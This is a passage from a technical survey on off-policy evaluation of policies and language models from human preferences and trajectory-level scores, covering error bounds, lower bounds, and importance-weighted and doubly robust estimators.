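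The same argument works for logged data with exact occupancy weights. Under the weighted distribution $d_\beta$, a backward step followed by a regression shrinks differences by a factor of at most $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$, so the reward error enters with the multiplier

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma/\sqrt\beta}.$$

For $\gamma=\beta=0.9$, this is 19.5 instead of 10. With estimated weights, the extra error depends on how far outside the class the backward steps under the fitted reward land, and an irregular fitted reward could make them land further outside.

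### Why matching the usual rate does not settle the question

With enough comparisons and a favourable reward, the bound of Li and colleagues has the same rate as the bound of Ji and colleagues for recorded rewards. Li and colleagues conclude that evaluation from human preferences is as efficient as standard evaluation. But both results are upper bounds for FQE, so their matching rates do not rule out a better method that improves on both.

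There is good reason to expect a better method, because the rate $K^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ is the best possible for estimating an entire smooth function in root-mean-square error, and a policy value is only a single number. It is an average over many states and actions, so errors in different places can cancel.

The gap is easy to see in a one-step problem with recorded rewards between 0 and 1. If the analyst knows how much more often the target policy takes each action than the behaviour policy does, the average of the recorded rewards, weighted by these ratios, is an unbiased estimate. Its standard error is at most

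$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2}{K}},$$

whatever the dimension. With $1+\chi^2=4$ and $K=1{,}000{,}000$, that is 0.002. Under the same conditions with $d=8$ and $\alpha=2$, the leading term for FQE is $\sqrt4\times0.1=0.2$.

The advantage can survive when the analyst has to estimate the ratios. Van der Laan and Kallus analyse an estimator that uses reweighted records to correct the bias of a fitted Q-function. Apart from sampling noise of order $1/\sqrt n$, they bound its error by

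$$(1+\sqrt\gamma)\times(\text{error in the ratios})\times(\text{error in the Q-function}).$$

This applies to the value multiplied by $1-\gamma$. If both errors are 0.1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the product is about 0.02. When both errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the product shrinks faster than the sampling noise, and the Q-function's slow rate no longer matters. When rewards are fitted rather than recorded, this correction fixes only the transition part. The error in $\hat r$ stays in the estimate uncorrected, since the log contains nothing to check it against.

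A lower bound shows how much of the reward error is unavoidable. It uses two problems with known transitions. Every option at every step has a reward of 1/2 in the first problem and $1/2+\delta$ in the second. The fixed option is worth 0 in both. The policy values differ by $H\delta$, and a method can tell the two problems apart only by using the comparisons.

Every pair contains two equally good options, so the only informative event is whether a person picks the fixed option. Its log-odds differ by $\delta$ between the two problems, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes whose log-odds differ by $\delta$ is at most $\delta^2/8$. Over $HK_{HF}$ independent comparisons, it is at most $HK_{HF}\delta^2/8$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs between the problems by at most

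$$\sqrt{\frac{HK_{HF}\,\delta^2}{16}}=\frac{\delta\sqrt{HK_{HF}}}{4}.$$

With $\delta=2/\sqrt{HK_{HF}}$, this is 1/2. Any rule for telling the problems apart must therefore be wrong with probability at least 1/4 in one of them. An estimate that was always within $H\delta/2$ of the true value would tell them apart, so in at least one problem, with probability at least 1/4, every method has an error of at least

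$$\frac{H\delta}{2}=\sqrt{\frac{H}{K_{HF}}}.$$

The argument requires $\delta\le1/2$, which holds when $HK_{HF}\ge16$. It applies even if the analyst knows that the reward is the same at every step and pools all the comparisons.

A version of the argument includes distribution shift. Suppose the shift is the same at every step, and let the reward difference be proportional to the ratio between the target policy's visits and the compared options. If that ratio is bounded and smooth enough to belong to the reward class, and $K_{HF}$ is large, the lower bound becomes of order

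$$\sqrt{\frac{H(1+\chi^2)}{K_{HF}}}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ in $\kappa_2$ is therefore unavoidable in such cases, but the rest of the reward term may be avoidable. With $H=10$, no shift and 1,000 comparisons per step, the lower bound is 0.1, while the reward term of the revised upper bound, with smoothness 4 and two known features, is 1. With a million comparisons per step, they are 0.003 and 0.1.

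If the reward is linear in a fixed number of known features, maximum likelihood reaches the rate $K_{HF}^{-1/2}$ when the comparisons cover the relevant directions. The theorem's rate for smooth rewards without this linear form is slower, and no later work seems to have closed the gap for the multi-step problem that Li and colleagues posed.

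## When people compare whole trajectories instead of single steps

Li and colleagues' guarantee assumes that people compare single decisions, but raters usually judge longer stretches of behaviour, often a complete episode. An episode's sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) note in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that people who rate language models judge whole outputs rather than single tokens, and that a patient's outcome in a clinical trial is known only after the full course of treatment. If such a judgement depends on the trajectory's total reward, the data constrain only sums of step rewards, and a new policy may combine the steps in ways that no logged sum covers.

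### Equal totals, different values

Suppose a log combines sessions from two old versions of a two-step tutor. One version gave only hints and the other only exercises. Ignoring the pupil's state, two different reward functions fit every session equally well:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Hint at step 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hint at step 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Exercise at either step | 0.3 | 0.3 |
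| Total for two hints | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total for two exercises | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value of a hint followed by an exercise | 0.9 | 0.5 |

We could not tell whether the new policy's value is 0.9 or 0.5, however many ratings of these sessions we collected. Yet the log covers each step well, since hints and exercises each make up half the records at both steps.

If a single old tutor had instead flipped a coin at each step, some sessions would contain a hint followed by an exercise, and the analyst could use their ratings to evaluate that sequence. With 20 steps there are about a million possible sequences, and a log would miss most of them. The analyst doesn't need them all, because he or she can estimate each step's contribution from many different sequences and add the contributions up. One harmless ambiguity remains. Raising all rewards at step 1 by 0.1 and lowering all rewards at step 2 by 0.1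 leaves every total and every policy value unchanged.

### From errors in totals to errors in policy values

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turned this idea into a general argument. They concluded that learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon, if the data have standard coverage. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use a sharpened version of the key inequality. Let $E$ be the error in a trajectory's total fitted reward, $\pi$ the target policy and $\pi_0$ the behaviour policy. Let $C$ be the maximum density ratio between their visits to any state and action at any step. Then

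$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[E]\big)^2\le HC\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[E^2].$$

The left side is the squared reward part of the error in the policy value. The right side involves only the logged trajectories and step-level coverage.

A short proof treats the error at each step as if it were a reward. Let $A_h(s,a)$ be the advantage of an action: the expected remaining error after taking it and then following $\pi_0$, minus the average over the actions $\pi_0$ might take in that state. The difference between the two policies' average errors is exactly

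$$\mathbb E_\pi[E]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[E]=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_\pi\big[A_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

In the logged data the advantages at different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to at most the variance of $E$. With $\chi_h^2$ for the chi-square divergence at step $h$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|\mathbb E_\pi[E]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[E]\big|\le\sqrt{\sum_{h=1}^H\chi_h^2}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(E)}.$$

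Suppose the behaviour policy flips a coin at each of 20 steps and the target policy always takes the same action. Each $\chi_h^2$ is then 1. If the errors in the trajectories' total rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, they shift the estimated difference between the two policies' values by at most 0.45. Treating each trajectory as a single option would give a bound of about 102.

The proof requires a behaviour policy whose choices depend only on the current step and state. Otherwise the advantage of an action also depends on what happened earlier. The combined log of the two old tutors doesn't meet this condition, because the first action reveals which version is running and therefore what it will do next. Logs often pool several policies, so this restriction is substantial.

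### Learning from one score per trajectory

Ren and Xie first study logs of $n$ trajectories, each with a single score between 0 and $H$ whose mean is the trajectory's total reward. Their algorithm fits step rewards so that their sums match the scores, and Q-functions that are consistent with those rewards. Among the combinations that fit well, it favours one that gives the current policy a low estimated value relative to the behaviour policy. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values and repeats.

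The reward class must contain the true reward, and Bellman completeness must hold for every candidate reward, not just the true one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learned policy's value then falls short of the best policy's by at most order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac Cn},$$

where $C$ measures coverage of the best policy. A shortfall of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. For recorded step rewards, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

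They also prove that, for long horizons and $n\ge64H^2$, every method has an expected shortfall of at least $H^2/(1024\sqrt n)$ on some problem. The hard problems have one state per step and two actions, one of which is slightly better. Each action appears in the log with probability 1/2, so $C=2$. Each score is 0 or $H$, with the probability set so that its mean is the total reward.

Ren and Xie say the bounds match and attribute the extra factor of $H$ to compressing $H$ rewards into one label. Three qualifications come from a new check, not a published critique. The lower bound covers only $C=2$, so it doesn't establish how the shortfall must grow with $C$. The scores in the hard problems are also far noisier than sums of rewards usually are. A sum of 20 independent rewards of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 2.2, whereas a score that is 0 or 20 with equal probability has one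 of 10. If the scores were sums of independent 0-or-1 rewards, simple regression would reduce the shortfall to order $H^{3/2}/\sqrt n$.

The upper bound's hidden logarithm includes the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The hard problems use at least $e^{H/8}$ candidates, so this logarithm is proportional to $H$. On these problems the upper bound, as proved, is therefore of order $H^{5/2}/\sqrt n$, which leaves a gap of $\sqrt H$ between the upper and lower bounds.

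### Evaluating a fixed policy from the same scores

Much of the argument applies to evaluation. The bound on the fitted totals doesn't involve a policy at all, and the inequality that moves from totals to policy values holds for any policy the log covers. If the reward class $\mathcal R$ is finite, combining the two bounds the reward part of the evaluation error, up to constants, by

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

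with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $C$ has to measure coverage of the target policy rather than the best one. The bound even holds for all covered policies at once, including policies chosen with the same data, because they share one fitted reward. FQE still adds the transition part of the error, with its own completeness assumption.

The steps that improve the policy have no role in evaluation, and neither does the deliberate underestimation.

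Lower bounds don't carry over automatically, and here the answer changes. In Ren and Xie's hard problems, consider a target policy with a fixed action at each step. Let $Y$ be a trajectory's score and $S$ the number of logged actions that match the target policy's minus the number that don't. The two actions' rewards always average 1/2, so the average over the log of

$$\frac H2+\Big(Y-\frac H2\Big)(1+S)$$

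is an unbiased estimate of the policy value. Its standard error is about $H^{3/2}/(2\sqrt n)$. With 100 steps and 640,000 trajectories, this is 0.63. Someone who used the same data to pick the action with the higher average score at each step would lose about 2.1 on average when the reward gap is least favourable. Learning requires 100 separate choices, and every wrong one costs something, whereas the errors in a fixed sum partly cancel.

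Evaluation needs its own lower bound. Take one problem in which the target policy's action is better at every step, and another in which it is worse at every step. With a gap of $\Delta=\tfrac14\sqrt{H/n}$ between the two actions' rewards, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in the probability of any event to 1/2. The policy values differ by $H\Delta$, so in at least one problem every method has an error of at least

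$$\frac{H^{3/2}}{8\sqrt n}$$

with probability at least 1/4. On these problems, then, evaluating a fixed policy takes on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, while learning takes at least the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

Fitting the reward first and using it afterwards is safe with a fixed log, but not for a learner collecting new data. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that a wrong reward can trap such a learner in regions where it gathers no data that would correct the reward. They also construct two-step problems with known transitions in which learning from outcomes takes a number of samples exponential in the number of reward parameters, while learning from step rewards takes only polynomially many. Evaluation from a log avoids the trap only because it assumes the coverage that the learner would have to achieve by exploring.

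### From scores to preferences

Ren and Xie extend their upper bound to pairs of trajectories drawn independently from the behaviour policy. People choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model, with total rewards in place of step rewards and a noise parameter $T$. The shortfall is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{1+\frac1{\alpha_C}}\left(H^2\sqrt{\frac Cn}+\sqrt{\frac{c_CHC}{n}}\right),$$

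where

$$\alpha_C=\frac{1}{2T^2\,\big(2+e^{H/T}+e^{-H/T}\big)}.$$

$\alpha_C$ is $1/(2T^2)$ times the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible difference in totals. The other constant, $c_C$, limits how much the log-likelihood can fluctuate and grows roughly in proportion to $H/T$.

Ren and Xie describe the result as preserving the $H^2$ rate up to constants of the preference model. But if totals range up to $H$ and the noise stays the same, those constants grow exponentially with the horizon. For $T=1$, they multiply the required data as follows:

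| Horizon | Multiplier $1+1/\alpha_C$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 302 |
| 10 | 44,000 |
| 20 | 970 million |

If raters' noise grew in proportion to episode length ($T=H$), the multiplier would be only about $10H^2$, or roughly 1,000 for ten steps. Comparing short segments instead of whole episodes also limits the range of total rewards.

The exponential factor is probably too large for many logs, because the theorem uses the slope at the largest possible difference in total reward. If each of 20 steps earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, most pairs of trajectories have fairly similar totals, and the average slope is 0.11, compared with two billionths at a difference of 20.

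For evaluation, the same lemmas give an explicit bound. If the analyst fits the reward by maximum likelihood, the reward part of the error in the target policy's value relative to the behaviour policy's is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{HC\,c_C\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{2\alpha_C\,n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. As with single steps, comparisons alone can't supply either policy's absolute value.

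Zhan and colleagues make weaker assumptions about rewards and pay for it in coverage. Their reward can depend on the whole trajectory in any way, so it need not be a sum over steps. Their algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, then picks the policy whose lead over a reference is largest under the least favourable of these. When the transition probabilities are known, the number of comparisons that suffices is of order

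$$\frac{C_r^2\,\kappa^2\log\mathcal N}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $C_r$ is their coverage coefficient for pairs of trajectories, $\log\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class, and $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope. For total rewards up to 10, $\kappa^2$ is 485 million, compared with Ren and Xie's 44,000, so the dependence on the slope is much worse. Unknown transitions add a second error term, which grows with the horizon and with the largest possible total reward.

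The coverage coefficient can also be very large. In the example with 20 coin flips, $C_r^2$ is about 524,000 if the reward can be any function of the trajectory. If the reward is a sum over steps, the inequality for totals reduces this to 10.

Zhan and colleagues nevertheless prove that step-level coverage isn't enough, even for rewards that are sums. For any $C>1$, there are problems with step-level coverage $C$ on which the shortfall doesn't shrink however many comparisons the learner has. This is consistent with Ren and Xie's result, which assumes that both trajectories in a pair come from a single Markov behaviour policy. Zhan and colleagues allow the two trajectories to come from arbitrary distributions and require only one of those distributions to cover the target policy. This difference matters for the log from the two old tutors. The best policy is a hint followed by an exercise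 under reward A and the reverse under reward B, and the learner can't determine from comparisons between the logged sessions which reward is correct.

Part of this guarantee also applies to evaluation. The bound on the fitted differences between trajectories does not depend on the policy, and if the coverage coefficient is defined with an absolute value, the bound limits the error in the target policy's lead over the reference. Extending the lower bound from learning to evaluation would again need a separate argument. In the tutoring example that argument is immediate, because the target policy has value 0.9 under one reward and 0.5 under the other, which leaves its lead over the old tutors undetermined.

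### When every step has to succeed

The results for sums fail when a trajectory counts as a success only if every step succeeds. The policy value is then the probability of complete success. Ren and Xie prove an exponential lower bound with a problem that resembles guessing a password. Each of $H$ steps has one correct action out of two, and the log chooses at random. Every method has an expected shortfall of at least

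$$\tfrac14\big(1-n\,2^{1-H}\big)$$

on some password. With 30 steps, even 268 million trajectories leave a shortfall of 1/8, although step-level coverage is only 2. If the log recorded success at each step, a single trajectory would reveal the whole password, because a failed action means that the other one is correct.

In this case, the same construction does give a lower bound for evaluation. The target policy enters one particular sequence, which is the password in one problem but not in the other, so the policy's value is 1 in the first problem and 0 in the second. The logs differ only if they contain one of the two passwords, which happens with probability at most $n2^{1-H}$. If they contain neither, any estimate is off by at least 1/2 in one of the two problems.

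Ren and Xie also identify outcomes that are not sums of step rewards but are still tractable. One of their conditions concerns how well the outcome preserves differences between candidate step rewards. For each pair of candidates, they add up the average squared difference in reward at each step, then divide the total by the average squared difference in outcomes. The amount of data required grows in proportion to the largest such ratio. In the password example, the largest ratio is at least $H2^{H-1}$, so the guarantee does not get around the lower bound.

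### Reconstructing step rewards from real feedback

Gao and colleagues studied the evaluation problem directly, using one numerical score at the end of each episode instead of pairwise comparisons. They note that participants, such as surgery patients, often can't repeat a procedure and rank the experiences.

The method trains a recurrent network that takes a logged trajectory and its score and assigns a human reward to each step. The discounted rewards should add up to the score. Many assignments would satisfy this, so a second network maps situations into a compact space, and a penalty pulls each step's reward towards the scores of trajectories that passed through similar situations. Standard evaluation methods then use the reconstructed rewards as if someone had recorded them.

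This can be invalid even when the totals match. If the network credits the entire score to the first step, an importance-sampling estimate that weights each reward only by the actions taken so far would correct for the first action alone. It would estimate the value of following the target policy for one step and the behaviour policy afterwards. The penalty discourages such assignments, but the paper's proposition about importance sampling concerns its variance, not this bias. Both real-world logs also pooled several behaviour policies, so Ren and Xie's lemmas would not apply directly.

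Gao and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ways of filling in the step rewards. One assigned the whole score to the last step, and the other used the environment's own rewards, corrected at the last step to match the score. They tested all three with four evaluation methods: importance sampling, a doubly robust estimator, FQE and DICE, which estimates how often the target policy visits each state and action.

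One experiment involved four patients with Parkinson's disease, whose implants adjusted the strength of deep brain stimulation every two seconds. Each session lasted over ten minutes, or at least 300 steps. Half the score came from the patient's satisfaction rating, and the rest from hand-grasp speed and tremor. Each patient had six target policies, and each policy was tested in the clinic for more than 100 minutes to establish its true value. Reconstruction reduced the average error and improved the ranking of policies for all four evaluation methods. It made little difference to the quality of the top-ranked policy, because clinicians had screened the policies beforehand and several were about equally good.

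The other experiment used records from 1,288 students in a probability course. For each of 12 problems, a tutoring program told the student to work alone, offered hints or showed the solution. The score was the normalised improvement between exams before and after the problems. Records from 1,148 students over four years formed the log, and 140 students in the fifth year provided the true values of four target policies. The average absolute errors were:

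| Evaluation method | Score at last step | Environment rewards | Reconstructed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Doubly robust | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| DICE | 2.33 | 3.19 | 1.01 |
| FQE | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Reconstruction again gave the lowest error in every row. Compared with placing the score at the last step, it raised the rank correlation with the true values from 0.40 to 0.80 for importance sampling, but only from 0.40 to 0.47 for FQE. It led to a better top-ranked policy only with DICE. There were four target policies with an average of 35 students each, so the true values are uncertain and the rankings are weaker evidence than the errors.

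Gao and colleagues also report better estimates than the baselines in a simulated visual question-answering task, which involved no human participants.

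## Importance-weighted and doubly robust estimates for single responses

When a language model gives one response per prompt, there are no transitions to learn, so FQE is unnecessary. The analyst only has to estimate an average over the new model's responses, using people's judgements of an older model's responses. If the goal is to estimate how often the new model would win, rather than its latent reward, each recorded choice is a direct observation of the outcome and can be used to check the fitted reward. With several steps, the transition data could not correct the fitted reward.

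### Three estimators and one proof

Suppose each of $n$ records contains a prompt $x_i$, a response $a_i$ from the behaviour policy $\pi_0$, and an outcome $Y_i$ between 0 and 1. The outcome can be a score, or 1 if a rater preferred the response to an opponent's and 0 otherwise. Let $r(x,a)$ be the average outcome for response $a$ to prompt $x$, and let $v$ be the average of $r$ over the prompts and the target policy's responses.

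The direct method fits a function $\hat r$ and averages it over the target policy's responses:

$$\hat v_{DM}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

Importance weighting does without a fitted function and reweights the recorded outcomes:

$$\hat v_{IW}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_iY_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

Ackermann and colleagues used such ratios to refit a reward model, whereas here they enter the value estimate itself. The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and adds the reweighted errors of the fitted function on the logged responses:

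$$\hat v_{DR}=\hat v_{DM}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(Y_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

Suppose the analyst fits $\hat r$ and estimated weights $\hat w$ on separate data. Averaging a function under the target policy is the same as averaging $w$ times that function under the behaviour policy, so

$$\mathbb E[\hat v_{DR}]-v=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[w\hat r+\hat w(r-\hat r)-wr\big]=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[(\hat w-w)(r-\hat r)\big].$$

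The doubly robust estimate has zero bias if either the weights or the fitted function is correct. If both are wrong, the bias is at most the product of their root-mean-square errors.

Suppose every prompt has two possible responses. Response A beats the opponent 90% of the time and response B 50%. The old model gives A 20% of the time and the new model 80%, so the new model's true win rate is 82%. The analyst wrongly estimates that A wins 70% of the time and that the old model gives A 25% of the time.

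| Estimator | Average estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.66 | −0.16 |
| Importance weighting | 0.68 | −0.14 |
| Doubly robust | 0.79 | −0.03 |

Correcting either mistake would bring the doubly robust average to 0.82.

### From variance to sample size

Importance weighting reaches a standard error of $\varepsilon$ with at most $(1+\chi^2)/\varepsilon^2$ records, by the earlier bound for exact weights. In the example, importance weighting needs about 5,600 records for a standard error of 0.02. The doubly robust estimator needs about 750 if the fitted function is correct and 1,000 if it predicts 0.7 for A. It needs fewer because the large weights multiply only the part of the outcome that the fitted function did not predict.

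As when refitting a reward, long responses can get very large weights because the per-token ratios multiply. If each of 100 tokens is 1.1 times as likely under the new model as under the old one, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. In a log of 10,000 records, a win for that response would add 1.38 to the estimated win rate, though the true win rate can't exceed 1.

Few responses are so extreme, because the ratios average to 1 over the old model's output. Suppose the old model chooses between two options with equal probability at each token, and the new model picks one of them 55% of the time. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and the average squared weight grows by 1% per token. It is 2.7 after 100 tokens but 21,000 after 1,000. For a standard error of 0.02, the formula gives about 6,800 records at 100 tokens and 52 million at 1,000.

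### Whether the first response is the favourite

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, apply all three estimators to rankings. For each prompt, the old model draws an ordered list of $K$ different responses from $L$ candidates, and a rater ranks the list. They assume that raters follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists. The policy value is the probability that the first response in a model's list is the rater's favourite on that list.

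This value measures whether a model's ordering agrees with the rater's, so a model with worse responses can score higher. For $K=2$, a model that splits its probability evenly between two excellent responses with reward 3 has a value of 50%. A model that nearly always gives a mediocre response with reward 1, followed by a poor one with reward −2, has a value of 95%, although raters would prefer the first model's opening response to the second's 88% of the time.

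Importance weighting uses the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for an ordered list, and seven responses can be ordered in 5,040 ways. Because the rater's choice depends only on which responses are in the list, not on their order, Bhargava and colleagues reduce the variance by weighting each record by the ratio of the probabilities of generating that set of responses. They also replace the recorded outcome with the probability that the target policy would have put the rater's favourite first.

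Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and both appear in every list. The old model puts A first 90% of the time, the new model puts A first 10% of the time, and raters prefer B 70% of the time. Weighting by ordered lists gives a weight of 9 to the rare lists that start with B. Weighting by sets gives every record a weight of 1 and an outcome of 0.9 if the rater chose B and 0.1 if the rater chose A. Both methods average to the true value of 0.66, but weighting by sets needs only about 1/39 as many records.

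In their published formula for sets, Bhargava and colleagues compute the probability that the favourite comes first as its share of the set's total probability, $\pi(a)/\sum_{a'\in S}\pi(a')$. When a model draws responses one after another without replacement, this is correct only if the list includes every candidate ($K=L$). This objection comes from a new check, not a published critique.

Suppose there are three candidates with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each list contains two of them, and raters always prefer the more likely response. The true value is then 0.643, but the formula averages 0.714 even when the old and new models are identical. The analyst can fix this by summing the probabilities of all orderings of the set that start with the favourite, then dividing by the probability of the set.

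Bhargava and colleagues prove that the estimators are unbiased but do not prove a finite-sample rate. Their argument for the doubly robust estimators assumes that the fitted reward is either exactly right or independent of the records it is combined with. If the analyst fits the reward on those same records, some bias remains in finite samples.

Their simulations used seven candidate responses, 16 features and, by default, 3,000 records with lists of two responses. In each of 50 runs, they evaluated five policies, all random perturbations of the behaviour policy. When the reward model had the right form, the doubly robust estimator with set weights had the lowest error, followed by the ordinary doubly robust estimator. Importance weighting by ordered lists did worst when the lists contained all seven responses. When they added noise to the reward model's features, the direct method became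 worse than the weighting methods, while the doubly robust estimators were less affected.

They also tested the estimators on 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses per prompt from popular language models. The behaviour policy used the probabilities that Phi3 assigned to those responses, and the target policies mixed these with the probabilities from Llama3. For lists longer than two, weighting by sets did best, followed by the two doubly robust estimators, which were almost identical. Weighting by ordered lists did worst at every length. For lists of two, the direct method worked well, but only because most pairs were close to evenly matched, so a constant guess of 50% would have been nearly right and the weights only added noise.

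### Using each comparison twice

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate a more familiar quantity from comparisons: the target policy's win rate against the reference policy that produced the log. Each record contains two independent responses from the reference policy, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a choice $Z$, which is 1 if the rater preferred $y_1$. Let $\hat g(x,y,y')$ be the fitted probability that $y$ beats $y'$, and $\hat w_1$ and $\hat w_2$ the two responses' estimated weights. Each record contributes

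$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^2\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_j)\big]+\frac{\hat w_1-\hat w_2}{2}\,\big(Z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big),$$

and the estimate is the average contribution. The first part is the direct method, with the logged responses as opponents. The second part is the correction. Either logged response can stand in for the target policy's, so each comparison counts once as a win and once as a loss, which lowers the variance. The method doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, since $\hat g$ can be any model of pairwise choice.

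However, the correction works only if the fitted probabilities for the two orders, $\hat g(x,y,y')$ and $\hat g(x,y',y)$, add up to 1. They may not if a language-model judge overrates whichever response comes first. If the judge always adds 0.1 to the first response's probability, the estimate is 0.1 too high even with exact weights, because the two halves of the correction cancel. Averaging the judge's predictions over both orders removes this error.

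The main theorem gives the mean squared error as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+O\Big(\frac{e_g+e_w}{n}\Big)+O\big(e_g^2e_w^2\big).$$

Here $e_g$ and $e_w$ are the root-mean-square errors of the preference model and of the estimated reference policy (relative to the true one), and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one record's contribution when both are exact. The first term is the efficiency bound, the smallest error any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. The theorem requires bounded weights and fitted functions that are independent of the evaluation records. Analysts can ensure independence by fitting on one part of the data, correcting with another, then swapping the parts. The bound on the weights is harder to meet, because the constants hidden in the theorem can be as large as the token example suggests.

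Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on generated film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human raters. The target policy's true win rate was 0.681. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong preference model and a model without the fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy. Over 500 simulations, the error when both were wrong barely fell beyond 800 comparisons. It was much smaller when one was correct, and when both were correct the mean squared error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

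They also trained policies to maximise the estimate, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, a GPT-4o judge preferred their summaries to those of seven variants of direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. In a dialogue test, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat standard reward-based training 57% of the time. These results concern policy learning. Training also capped the weights, which improves stability but gives up exact bias correction.

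### How slow fits can give a fast estimate

As with van der Laan and Kallus's corrected estimator, the errors of the two fitted functions multiply, so their slow rates stop mattering once both errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Suppose there are a million records, so the sampling error is about 0.001, and ignore constants:

| Rate for each fitted function | Error of each | Product |
|---|---|---|
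| $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| $n^{-1/6}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the direct method would have an error of about 0.01 and would need a billion records to reach 0.001, which the corrected estimate already achieves. In the last row, the product still dominates. One function can converge more slowly than $n^{-1/4}$ if the other converges enough faster to compensate.

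Convergence faster than $n^{-1/4}$ is hard to achieve for the smooth functions in the earlier theorems. The rate $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ is fast enough only if $\alpha>d/2$, so on a 20-dimensional surface both functions would need a smoothness above 10. But an analyst who can compute both models' probabilities knows the weights exactly, so $e_w=0$. A preference model that converges slowly, or is even wrong, then increases the variance but causes no bias.

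### Best-of-N policies

One common way to improve a model's output is to draw $N$ responses and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that an analyst can evaluate such a policy without knowing the probability of any response. Suppose a response outscores a share $u$ of the model's other responses, with no ties. It wins if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$, and it could be any of the $N$ draws. Its weight is therefore

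$$w=Nu^{N-1}.$$

The analyst can estimate $u$ by drawing more responses to the same prompt and scoring them. The weight never exceeds $N$, however long the text is. Since $u$ is uniformly distributed over the model's own responses, the average squared weight is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$.

The main theorem covers the average reward of a best-of-$N$ policy when the log contains one numerical score per prompt. The error of the doubly robust estimator, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, approaches a normal distribution even if the fitted reward is wrong. The theorem requires no condition on a product of errors, because the estimated weights are unbiased once the analyst draws at least $N-1$ extra responses per prompt. If the fitted reward is also consistent and the number of extra responses grows, the estimator reaches the efficiency bound.

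In a simulation with a misspecified reward and $N=256$, the direct method was off by 0.369 and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. The doubly robust estimate had a bias of 0.003, and its intervals contained the true value 94% of the time.

Schweisthal and colleagues also used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three language models, two scoring models and 3,973 prompts. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At $N=256$, the root-mean-square error was between 0.04 and 0.10 for the doubly robust estimate and between 0.16 and 0.20 for importance weighting. The direct method had the lowest error in all six combinations of language model and scoring model, between 0.01 and 0.10, but its intervals never contained the true value. It had modest bias and almost no variance, while weighting reduced the effective sample for the other two methods to about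 25 prompts. The doubly robust intervals were also too narrow, with coverage between 75% and 90%.

In an appendix, Schweisthal and colleagues extend the method to comparisons, giving formulas but no experiments. If both logged responses come from the same model, estimating the probability that a best-of-$N$ response beats an ordinary one requires only the weight above, applied to the first response. Their formula uses each comparison in only one direction, so using it in both, as Xu and colleagues do, should lower the variance.

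### Correcting a latent score

*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) studies policies that send each prompt to one of several language models. The data are comparisons between two models' responses to the same prompt. The value of a routing policy is the average latent Bradley–Terry score of the models it picks, relative to a reference model with score zero. If no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, the target is the best-fitting set.

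With two models, their corrected score for a single comparison simplifies to

$$\hat\theta+\frac{Y-\hat m}{\hat m(1-\hat m)},$$

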